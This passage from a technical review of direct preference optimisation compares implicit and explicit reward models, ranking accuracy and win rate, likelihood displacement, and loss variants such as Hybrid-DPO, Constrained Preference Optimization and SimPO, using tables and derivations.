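| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

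After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model is better on all four versions of the UltraFeedback test. The table only partly supports Razin and colleagues' description of the implicit reward as less robust to changes of wording. Paraphrasing lowers both models' accuracy by between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowers the explicit model's accuracy more than the implicit model's. The explicit model leads by 10.6 points on the original answers, 10.8 on the paraphrases and only 2.9 on the French versions. With 200 pairs in each test set, 2.9 points is about six pairs.

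A simple version of the theory does not easily explain the French result, because a translation shares few tokens with the English training data. The implicit reward may depend on features that translation preserves, such as length and layout. French words are also very unlikely in an English context, so they do not compete with the English words the way "sure" competes with "yes".

Razin and colleagues explain the 10.6-point gap on the original test answers the same way they explain the other gaps, since new answers from the same dataset also express familiar content in new words. Lin and colleagues found much smaller gaps, of zero to 3 points, after training on UltraFeedback. They used far more data, so a larger share of the phrases in the test answers had probably appeared in training.

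In these runs, both kinds of model fitted their UltraFeedback training pairs almost completely, with accuracy above 99% and an average loss below 0.04. DPO used β = 0.01, and at that value a loss of 0.04 means that the policy margin has risen about 320 above the reference margin. Few pairs have deficits near that size, so the policies had very probably flipped most of the training pairs that their reference models misranked, unlike the Pythia models that Chen and colleagues analysed at an early checkpoint. The implicit reward still ranked only 64.6% of new pairs correctly.

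Results from a third kind of reward model support the emphasis on representations. This model scores an answer by the probability the language model assigns to "Yes" when prompted to judge whether the answer is good. The score is also a token probability, but the token is the same for every answer, so the answer's wording again affects the score only through the representation. After training on UltraFeedback, this model correctly ranked 71.4% of the original test pairs and 66.7% of the paraphrased ones, much closer to the explicit model's accuracy than to the implicit reward's.

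### Mathematics and code

The implicit reward did best on subjects that the training data did not cover. On code, it scored higher than the explicit reward model after both kinds of training, by 8 and 14 points. After training on UltraFeedback, it also scored 22 points higher on the RewardBench mathematics pairs, but the two were level on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

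For code, sensitivity to individual tokens may be an advantage. Lambert and colleagues note that the right and wrong programs in RewardBench often differ by one or two tokens. Such a bug may barely change a representation of the whole program, but it changes the probability of the tokens where it occurs.

Training on RewardMATH raised the explicit model's accuracy on the RewardBench mathematics pairs from 51.3% to 98.8%, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 51.5%. These results are harder to interpret because every preferred answer in the test is a human-written solution and every rejected one is a model's faulty attempt. A reward model can therefore score well by recognising whether a human or a model wrote the answer. The explicit model scored slightly higher on this test than on held-out RewardMATH pairs, which suggests that it had learned an easy cue of this kind.

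Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma 2B on the RewardBench reasoning pairs, which combine mathematics and code, do not show a consistent advantage for the implicit reward:

| Training data | Number of pairs in the dataset | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 22,000 | 73.6% | 62.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 65.0% | 70.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | 71.7% | 83.0% |

The implicit reward outperformed the explicit reward model only with the smallest dataset, and Razin and colleagues' training sets were smaller still. An explicit model's scoring layer is trained from scratch, so it may need many examples before it is useful on subjects it wasn't trained on, whereas the implicit reward starts from a language model that already assigns probabilities to mathematics and code. The three datasets also differ in content, so they can't confirm this explanation. Training on 2,000, 20,000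 and 200,000 pairs from the same dataset would test it directly.

### Ranking cycles without generating them

Some researchers had offered another explanation for the implicit reward's deficit, which is that a DPO model has to write answers as well as judge them, while an explicit reward model only has to judge them. Writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues show that the implicit reward can rank answers correctly even when the model can rarely generate a correct one. For example, a reference model might give all correct answers to a problem a combined probability of one in ten billion. If we multiply the probability of each correct answer by 2.7 and rescale, every correct answer has a higher implicit reward than every incorrect one, but the model will still almost never write a correct answer. They prove that for a reward margin of δ between correct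 and incorrect answers, the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

That factor is modest only when δ is small compared with β. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 gives a factor of $e^{100}$, so the theorem does not rule out that a trained model also learns to generate. Razin and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These cycles are easy to check but hard, in general, to find.

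They trained Pythia 1B both with DPO and as an explicit reward model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid cycle and one invalid route, and tested both versions on 200 more. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, a difference of about three pairs. When the DPO model had to produce a cycle, with one attempt per network, it failed on every training and test network.

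The difficulty of generating answers therefore can't explain in general why the implicit reward is less accurate. The experiment also shows that high implicit reward accuracy can be a poor guide to a model's own answers. All the routes list the same ten points, so differences in answer length can't help the implicit reward here as they might on chat data.

### The same model with and without its reference

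The most direct way to compare ranking accuracy is to score one DPO model twice on the same new pairs, once by its implicit reward and once by the policy's probabilities alone. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this for four DPO models, each trained on a different preference dataset with Tulu 2 13B as the reference. It also scored explicit reward models from the same series, trained on the same four datasets.

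| Training data | Policy alone | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4% | 62.1% | 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 53.6% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| Nectar | 44.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 47.8% | 57.5% | 52.2% |

The implicit reward is on average 9.5 points more accurate than the policy, whose rankings are no better than chance overall. DPO had learned something that applied to these pairs, but the policy's rankings don't show it because they also include the reference model's margin.

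Length may explain why the policy's accuracy is so close to 50%. The benchmark includes concise, detailed and formatted versions of each right and wrong answer, and compares all nine combinations. In the chat section, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400. A policy that always favoured the shorter version would be right on three combinations and wrong on three, and if it guessed on the three where the styles match, it would score 50% on average. The implicit reward is less sensitive to length.

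Unusually, the implicit reward also beat the explicit reward model on all four datasets. This may be because the benchmark suits the implicit reward. Two of the benchmark's four subjects are mathematics and code, and some wrong answers differ from the right one by a single word, such as "entanglement" instead of "superposition".

Liu and colleagues credit the reference model because accuracy dropped when they left it out of the score. This conclusion does not follow, because DPO trains the difference between the trained model's margin and the reference model's, and removing half of a trained score will usually make it less accurate. A fairer test also leaves the reference model out of training. Razin and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, and the resulting model behaved much like the ordinary implicit reward, with the same weakness on reworded answers and the same strength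 in other subjects.

The style bias that Deng and colleagues measured in DPO models on RM-Bench also occurs in explicit reward models. Tulu 2 DPO 13B ranked 86.9% of pairs correctly when the right answer also had the better style, but 37.7% when it had the worse style. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the explicit model with the highest overall score, the figures were 89.0% and 46.6%.

The policy scores are also indirect evidence that DPO flipped some rankings. All four models have the same reference model, so their policy accuracies would be identical if DPO had changed no rankings, but they range from 44.6% for Nectar to 54.4% for HH-RLHF. Those two policies must disagree on at least 9.8% of the benchmark, after its weighting of subjects, so at least one of them flipped about 5% or more of the reference model's rankings. Scoring the reference model, Tulu 2 13B, on the same pairs would show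 whether training on HH-RLHF corrected wrong rankings or training on Nectar reversed correct ones.

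## Ranking accuracy and the text a model writes

A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well, because training can greatly improve its answers while reversing few rankings. A model can also rank its training pairs correctly and write worse than it did before training. The ranking of two answers is most informative about a model's writing when both answers are very short, because the pair may then cover most of what the model would say.

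### How much two stored answers can show

Chen and colleagues prefer ranking accuracy to implicit reward accuracy because it describes the policy that people sample from. High accuracy on either measure does not guarantee good output. The Pythia model, for example, could rank Hamiltonian cycles with its implicit reward but could not produce them.

The main objection to their preference is that a model will almost never write either of the stored answers, whichever is more probable. In the running example, the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability of −50, so it would write that answer about once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. The preferred answer is 22,000 times less likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) note that preference datasets cover only a "minuscule portion" of possible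 prompts and answers.

A simple calculation shows how far ranking accuracy and the text a model writes can diverge. Suppose a model puts half its probability on helpful answers and half on unhelpful ones, with a huge number of individual answers of each kind. Training then raises the log-probability of every helpful answer by the same amount relative to every unhelpful one. Each stored pair has a helpful preferred answer and an unhelpful rejected one, and the reference margins are centred on zero with the same standard deviation as in the earlier estimates (46.69).

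| Relative rise in log-probability | Chance of writing a helpful answer | Misranked pairs that flip | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 70% | 1.5% | 50.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 3.4% | 51.7% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 14% | 57% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 72% | 86% |

By the time the model has practically stopped writing unhelpful answers, its ranking accuracy has risen by only 7 points. The small shifts add up over a huge number of answers, but a wrongly ranked stored pair flips only if the shift is larger than that pair's own deficit. Real training doesn't raise all good answers equally, so the table can't be used to work out how much any actual DPO run improved. But it does show that the low flip rate in the Pythia runs is compatible with a large change in what the model writes.

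### Win rate as the standard

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, turn the objection into a theorem. Both are also co-authors of Chen and colleagues' paper. They ask which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone, without an extra assumption such as the Bradley-Terry model, and they set two requirements:

- If the model always gives one answer and a comparison model always gives another, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the first answer.
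- If the model's output is a mixture of two distributions, its score must be the same mixture of their scores. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of comparison models.

They prove that only one family of measures meets both requirements:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0}\Big[h\big(P(y\succ y_0\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the comparison model and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. With $h(p)=p$, the formula gives the ordinary win rate. Each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy writes it. Ranking accuracy instead gives every stored pair the same weight, and it would not change if training made both answers in every pair a thousand times less likely.

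The theorem is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate". The second requirement allows only averages, so it excludes measures such as the quality of a model's worst 1% of answers, which may matter most for safety. The theorem also does not rule out using ranking accuracy to diagnose how training works, which is the only use Chen and colleagues defend. In practice, a win rate is only as reliable as its judge, and Chen and colleagues note that human raters are costly and language-model judges have their own biases.

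Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers gives a neat case of win rate rising without flips. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if both answers in each pair come from the model itself and the fine-tuning reaches its optimum, the new model's win rate over the old one is

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y}\big[\text{chance that } y \text{ beats another of the model's answers}\big]$$

Suppose raters prefer a helpful answer to an unhelpful one 90% of the time, and the model writes both kinds equally often. A helpful answer then beats a random answer from the same model 70% of the time, and an unhelpful one does so 30% of the time. The variance of these probabilities is 0.04, so the formula gives a win rate of 58% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raises the share of helpful answers from 50% to 70%. This case is the second row of the table above, where only 1.5% of misranked pairs flip,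 which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that such fine-tuning barely changes ranking accuracy. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia 2.8B, the win rate after fine-tuning was close to the formula's prediction.

DPO has no such guarantee. Zhang and Ranganath show that its loss can fall while the win rate also falls, for two reasons. First, a training step can improve the order of a pair in the dataset while moving more probability to bad answers outside it. Second, even if the policy generated new answers throughout training, the loss would measure how well its probability ratios predict raters' choices, not how often raters prefer its answers.

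### Win rate during DPO training

Chen and colleagues measured both ranking accuracy and win rate in two experiments. In the first, they trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with the same settings as in the runs used to track individual pairs. At checkpoints during the first epoch, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and a GPT-4 judge compared its answers with the reference model's.

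Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The decline began while the loss on held-out pairs was still falling, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. Chen and colleagues also plotted both measures against the distance between the model's current and starting weights, and found that the two measures rose together only while this distance was small.

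The early agreement is weak evidence that one measure predicts the other, because any two quantities that improve at the start of training will be correlated then. If this run resembled the one in the paper's main figure, ranking accuracy rose by at most about 5 points. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Within a single run, distance from the reference model also increases with training time, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

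The later fall in win rate has more support. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) at seven strengths of the KL penalty. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own. When the penalty was weak, the largest model's summaries were best within the first quarter of an epoch in most runs, and then got worse.

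They also found that implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better. A developer who picks the DPO checkpoint with the highest logged accuracy therefore has little reason to expect it to write best.

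These results concern the implicit reward, so they leave open whether the policy's own ranking would predict win rate better. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) addresses this more directly by tracking the average difference in log-likelihood between better and worse answers, without subtracting a reference model. The models that most raised the likelihood of better answers and lowered that of worse ones did not have the highest win probability. This average is not the same as ranking accuracy, though, because a few very long answers can dominate it.

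### Scaling the reference term

In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues changed how much the reference model counts in the loss. They multiplied the reference margin by a coefficient γ:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(M_\theta - \gamma M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The policy still starts as a copy of it. For the running pair at β = 0.1, the change has these effects:

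| γ | Loss before training | Weight before training | Loss at the flip | Rater agreement needed for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.127 | 88.1% |

A small γ gives misranked pairs extra weight from the start and makes their rankings easier to reverse. At γ = 2, the loss on the running example pair is low before training starts.

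Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B for five epochs at each of nine values of γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and measured the best model for each value. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction for γ of 1.25 and above, a range that contains only four models and excludes ordinary DPO. Among models with a smaller γ, higher ranking accuracy did not reliably come with a higher win rate.

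A larger γ also does more than hold the policy near the reference model. Repeating the derivation of the optimal policy with the new loss gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Setting γ = 2 squares the reference probabilities, which favours answers that were already likely under the reference model. If raters were evenly split on the running pair, the ideal policy margin would be −20, compared with −10 under ordinary DPO. This sharpening could affect win rate by itself, much as lowering the sampling temperature does, because both make likely text even likelier. The experiment therefore varies at least two things at once.

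Chen and colleagues speculate that when the policy is far from the reference model, increasing the reward margins further damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining. Neither experiment tests this directly. Zhang and Ranganath explain the same results without assuming such damage, because a fluent model can also shift probability to answers that raters like less. Reading the answers from the declining checkpoints would help decide between the two explanations. Broken or repetitive text would support the first, and fluent but less helpful text would support the second.

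### Online and offline training

Ordinary DPO is an offline method because its pairs come from a fixed dataset. In online training, the policy writes new pairs as it learns, and another model labels them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared the two by training T5 language models with 770 million parameters, using the IPO loss for both methods. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labeled the original dataset and judged the final answers.

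Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena votes. It also generally did better when the online and offline policies had moved equally far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence.

The online policies were nevertheless worse at classifying the stored pairs. Offline training raised accuracy on those pairs from chance to 60–70%, while the online policies stayed at about 50% or slightly below. Even among the offline results, accuracy had little relation to win rate. Tang and colleagues conclude that making an offline policy better at classifying its dataset is unlikely to improve its writing much.

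To test whether the online policies simply had better data, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs, and used them for offline training. This barely narrowed the gap, except on Chatbot Arena. Pairs written entirely by a strong, fully trained policy did not help either. Including answers from the model that training starts from did help. Each pair then had at least one answer that the policy was likely to write at the start of training. A stored pair seems to become less useful for training as the policy becomes less likely to write its answers, just as the pair's ranking becomes less informative about what the policy typically writes.

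The accuracy in these experiments is implicit reward accuracy, because the classifier subtracts the starting model's margin from the policy's. The results therefore count most directly against that measure, which training software logs, but they also bear on ranking accuracy. If the implicit reward is right on about half of the stored pairs, training has raised about half of the margins and lowered the rest. Unless the rises and falls differ greatly in size, about as many rankings should flip from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The online policies therefore probably wrote much better answers with about the same ranking accuracy as before training.

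Tang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely in every kind of run, with the steepest drop in offline training. Offline training often made the preferred answers unlikely and the rejected answers even less likely.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss falls. Usually both answers in a pair lose probability while the margin between them grows. Since probabilities sum to one, other answers must gain what these two lose. The displacement is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

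Some displacement is normal. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that if the reference model was fine-tuned on the preferred answers, those answers resemble its own samples. Their average log-ratio of policy to reference probability is then close to

$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

which is never positive and becomes more negative as the policy moves away. In their summarisation runs, win rate at first rose as the preferred summaries lost probability, and fell only later.

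An invented example shows how displacement can go badly wrong. A model answers with one of three words. It scores each word by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word, then turns the scores into probabilities. The vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". The model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", and the margin between their scores grows fastest when the internal state moves in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (0, −1). Subtracting the vectors cancels the part that the two words share, their negative meaning.

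| Word | Change in score after a step of length 3 | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0 | 85% | 30% |
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | +3 | 10% | 70% |

"No" is now about 340 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times. Ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy are both perfect on this pair, but the model usually outputs "Yes". The example holds the word vectors fixed, while real training also changes them.

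Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. They took statements from a personality dataset, fine-tuned three models to answer with the preferred word, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Some words that gained |
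|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless, since the model still agrees. In the other rows, the preferred and rejected words have similar meanings, and some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning. The effect occurs with a single prompt and one-word answers, so it doesn't depend on long answers or on conflicts between training pairs, although either could make it worse.

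For longer answers, their analysis leads to a similarity score based on the model's internal representations. If $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the representations just before token $k$ of the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

$$\Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k} h^-_{k}\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k h^+_k\Big\|^2$$

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. When Razin and colleagues trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the log-probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring group. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict this effect.

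The most serious case came from safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer unsafe requests, labelled refusals as preferred, and ran DPO to make the models refuse. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training mostly pushed one refusal below another. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores, refusal rates rose.

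Displacement is a separate problem from the failure to flip rankings. Razin and colleagues report that in their experiments the preferred answer was often more probable than the rejected one even as both lost probability. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy could have missed the loss of refusals. Implicit reward accuracy can miss the same kind of loss. Wills and colleagues, who proved guarantees for this measure, warn that it is not enough on its own to establish that a model's answers have improved.

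### When the order of two answers matters

The objection to ranking accuracy is strongest for long answers, because the model is very unlikely to write any given stored answer. It is much weaker when the two answers together have most of the probability. If a model must reply "Yes" or "No", a wrong ranking means it will usually give the wrong reply. The same is true of a multiple-choice test where the software selects the option with the highest likelihood. Even then, the probability of words outside the pair matters unless the software rules them out, as the displacement experiments show.

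Chen and colleagues also warn that poor ranking accuracy could create harmful feedback loops when language models judge other models' answers or help to train themselves. That follows if the system compares the likelihoods of the two answers. But many judges read both answers and write a verdict, so the relevant likelihood is that of the verdict. A model could misrank two essays by likelihood and still write a correct verdict on which is better.

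For ordinary chat models, Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of by loss. It is still unclear whether also considering ranking accuracy would improve that choice, because the studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with win rate on one model and one dataset, while Tang and colleagues and Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues covered more models or datasets but used implicit reward accuracy. Computing both accuracies and the win rate at the same checkpoints, with several datasets and values of β, would show whether either accuracy helps predict how well a model writes.

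## Changes to the loss, the reference or the data as tests of the explanation

If the reference model's wrong rankings keep the policy from ranking pairs correctly, weakening the reference term on misranked pairs should raise ranking accuracy. In the best-controlled test, ignoring the reference model on those pairs raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%. Reported results for most other modified versions of DPO include only win rates, which can rise even if no wrong rankings are reversed.

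The table shows the gradient weight that four losses give the running pair. The first three use β = 0.1. SimPO averages over tokens and needs a larger β, so its row uses β = 2, a target margin of 1 and two 50-token answers.

| Loss | Change from DPO | Weight before training | Weight at the flip | Evidence besides win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 0.50 | 0.27 | Flip counts, ranking accuracy |
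| Hybrid-DPO | Treats a negative reference margin as zero | 0.73 | 0.50 | Ranking accuracy |
| FocalPO | Gives less weight to pairs with a wrong implicit reward | 0.47 | 0.26 | None on policy rankings |
| SimPO | Drops the reference, averages over tokens, adds a target margin | 0.80 | 0.73 | Ranking accuracy |

### Hybrid-DPO

Yuan and colleagues designed Hybrid-DPO to prevent premature satisfaction. It uses the reference margin only when that margin is positive:

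$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(M_\theta - \max(0, M_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

This is ordinary DPO on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. On the running pair at β = 0.1, the loss starts at 1.313 and reaches 0.693 when the ranking flips. Any loss below 0.693 now guarantees a correct ranking, whichever answer the reference model ranks higher.

In the simplified calculation for a pair that trains alone, the time until its ranking flips is proportional to $\beta c + 1 - e^{-\beta c}$, where $c$ is again the reference model's deficit. The table compares this with plain DPO.

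| Deficit $c$ | Steps to a flip as a share of DPO's, β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 60% |
| 50 | 78% | 4% |

Hybrid-DPO also moves the optimum when raters disagree. A label for $y_w$ treats the reference model as neutral, but a label for $y_l$ swaps the two answers, which makes the reference margin positive, so it counts in full. With a share $\alpha$ of labels for $y_w$, the average loss on a misranked pair is

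$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(-\beta(M_\theta + c)\big)$$

At 70% agreement, the running pair's optimal margin is +5.9, compared with −1.53 under DPO. The optimum flips a pair when

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} > 2\,\sigma(\beta c)$$

The pair in the running example therefore needs 59.4% agreement instead of 73.1%. Since a sigmoid never exceeds 1, a two-thirds majority is enough for any pair, however large its deficit. Hybrid-DPO lowers the required agreement by giving up part of the KL penalty, so a higher ranking accuracy would not prove that DPO had failed at its own objective. When each pair has a single label, both losses push the margin up without limit and differ mainly in how fast they do so.

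To compare the two losses directly, Yuan and colleagues trained the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each loss, using β = 0.01 and identical settings. They also tried DPO with a small extra loss that raises the likelihood of the preferred answers.

| Method | Ranking accuracy, held-out pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
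| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| DPO with extra loss on preferred answers | 56.3% | 26.1% | 21.9% |
| Hybrid-DPO | 60.4% | 28.8% | 28.5% |

This supports the idea that the reference term limits ranking accuracy. The average policy margin on the pairs that the reference model misranked also rose faster and further under Hybrid-DPO. Yuan and colleagues did not count how many rankings flipped. But if the reference model misranked about half of the held-out pairs, the extra 4.5 points amount to a net correction of about 9% of the misranked pairs, so most of the wrong rankings evidently remained.

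Length could explain some of the gain. These margins are sums over tokens, so misranked pairs tend to be those with a longer preferred answer, and Hybrid-DPO gives these pairs more weight. A policy that only learned to assign higher probability to long answers would also rank more pairs correctly. The raw win rate rose by 6.6 points and the length-controlled win rate by 4.5, which is consistent with a shift towards longer answers. Comparing ranking accuracy on pairs of equal length would test whether the gain remains when length can't contribute to it.

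The headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO. This averages twelve gains, from three win rates for each of four models, and the gains range from 11% to 76%. The largest gain is on a benchmark where DPO won only 7.9% of comparisons.

These headline runs also used a SimPO-trained model as the reference and required the policy to exceed the clipped reference margin by a further 10. On the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points across the AlpacaEval scores, and clipping alone gave 4.7 of those points. The 41.2% therefore overstates the effect of the change to misranked pairs.

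### Constrained Preference Optimization

Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF objective and add a reward for large policy margins on the training pairs. Their Constrained Preference Optimization then subtracts a margin inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}}) - \tilde\gamma\big), \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

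The paper sets the coefficient λ, which it calls γ, to 0.25. For one-word answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the extra margin is a reasonable 1.25, but for whole answers it is far too large. The running pair's answers have log-probabilities of −60 and −50 under the reference model, which gives a margin of about $3 \times 10^{25}$. If an answer's log-probability is below about −89, its inverse probability is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and a 100-token answer can easily be that improbable.

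The paper's algorithm uses this formula as printed, with the probability of the whole answer, but the reported results can't have come from it. With such a margin, every pair would keep a weight of 1 throughout training, and changing λ from 0.15 to 0.20 would make no difference, but that change raised the length-controlled win rate from 26.3% to 32.6%. The formula also conflicts with the paper's bound on the approximation behind it. For an answer with a log-probability of −60 at β = 0.1, the bound requires λ below about $2 \times 10^{-28}$.

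An appendix gives a simpler version, described there as the most practical, that uses the same margin for all pairs. Alternatively, the code may use length-normalised probabilities. The table shows how each version would affect the running pair at β = 0.1, with answers of 58 and 40 tokens as before.

| Version of the margin | Size | Policy margin at which the loss is 0.693 | Weight before training | Weight at the flip |
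|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 0 | −10 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Constant, $2 \times 0.25$ | 0.5 | −5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Length-normalised probabilities | 1.58 | +5.8 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| As printed | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these versions singles out misranked pairs. The constant margin is the same for every pair, and the others depend on how improbable the two answers are, regardless of which is preferred. Swapping the labels of the pair in the running example would leave the margin unchanged. The method therefore tests whether pushing harder on the training pairs in general improves a model, not whether the reference model's errors block flips.

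On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Constrained Preference Optimization won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, compared with 28.9% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals nearly overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 26.57% and 25.09%, a difference of about one standard error for a test with 805 prompts.

Another experiment comes closer to measuring flips. Yang and colleagues deliberately made three bad reference models by training them on rejected answers, then ran DPO and Constrained Preference Optimization from each one. They tracked the share of training pairs in the mixed state, where the margin has improved but the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. That share rose at first under both methods. It then dropped quickly under Constrained Preference Optimization, while many pairs stayed in the mixed state under DPO.

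A pair can leave the mixed state by flipping or by falling back below its reference margin, so the number of pairs that leave is not exactly the number of flips. Flips are the more likely reason, because margins are generally pushed upwards. The length-controlled win rates were 24% to 28% for Constrained Preference Optimization and 15% to 17% for DPO. But the bad model was both the reference and the starting policy, so DPO's poor scores may come partly from a bad start. Keeping the original model as the starting policy and changing only the reference would isolate the effect of the reference term.

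### A second loss that matches Hybrid-DPO

Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter method, in which the preferred answer must lead by at least a fixed margin $k$. Its loss raises the reference margin by whatever it lacks to reach $k$. But

$$M_{\text{ref}} + \max(0,\; k - M_{\text{ref}}) = \max(M_{\text{ref}},\, k)$$

so this is Hybrid-DPO with a threshold of $k$ instead of zero. Both papers also give a smooth version, and those two formulas are equal as well. The two teams reached the same loss from different starting points, and Yang and colleagues' derivation gives Hybrid-DPO a justification as RLHF with a constraint on rankings.

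Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this second method still needs experiments, but they did test a "clipped-reference baseline", which is the same loss with $k$ = 0, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-controlled win rate was 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for Constrained Preference Optimization.

That comparison doesn't include a DPO result from the same judge. DPO scored 25.1% in the main comparison, which used an older judge. Switching to the newer judge raised Constrained Preference Optimization's score from 26.6% to 34.0%, so the clipped version may well have done worse than DPO. But Yuan and colleagues' ablation implies that clipping alone gained about 4 points over DPO on the same model. Clipping's benefit for win rates is therefore less certain than their results suggest, and nobody has repeated their measurement of ranking accuracy.

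### Dropping the reference model

Meng and colleagues remove the reference model altogether. Their SimPO loss compares average log-probabilities and requires a lead of $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - m\right)$$

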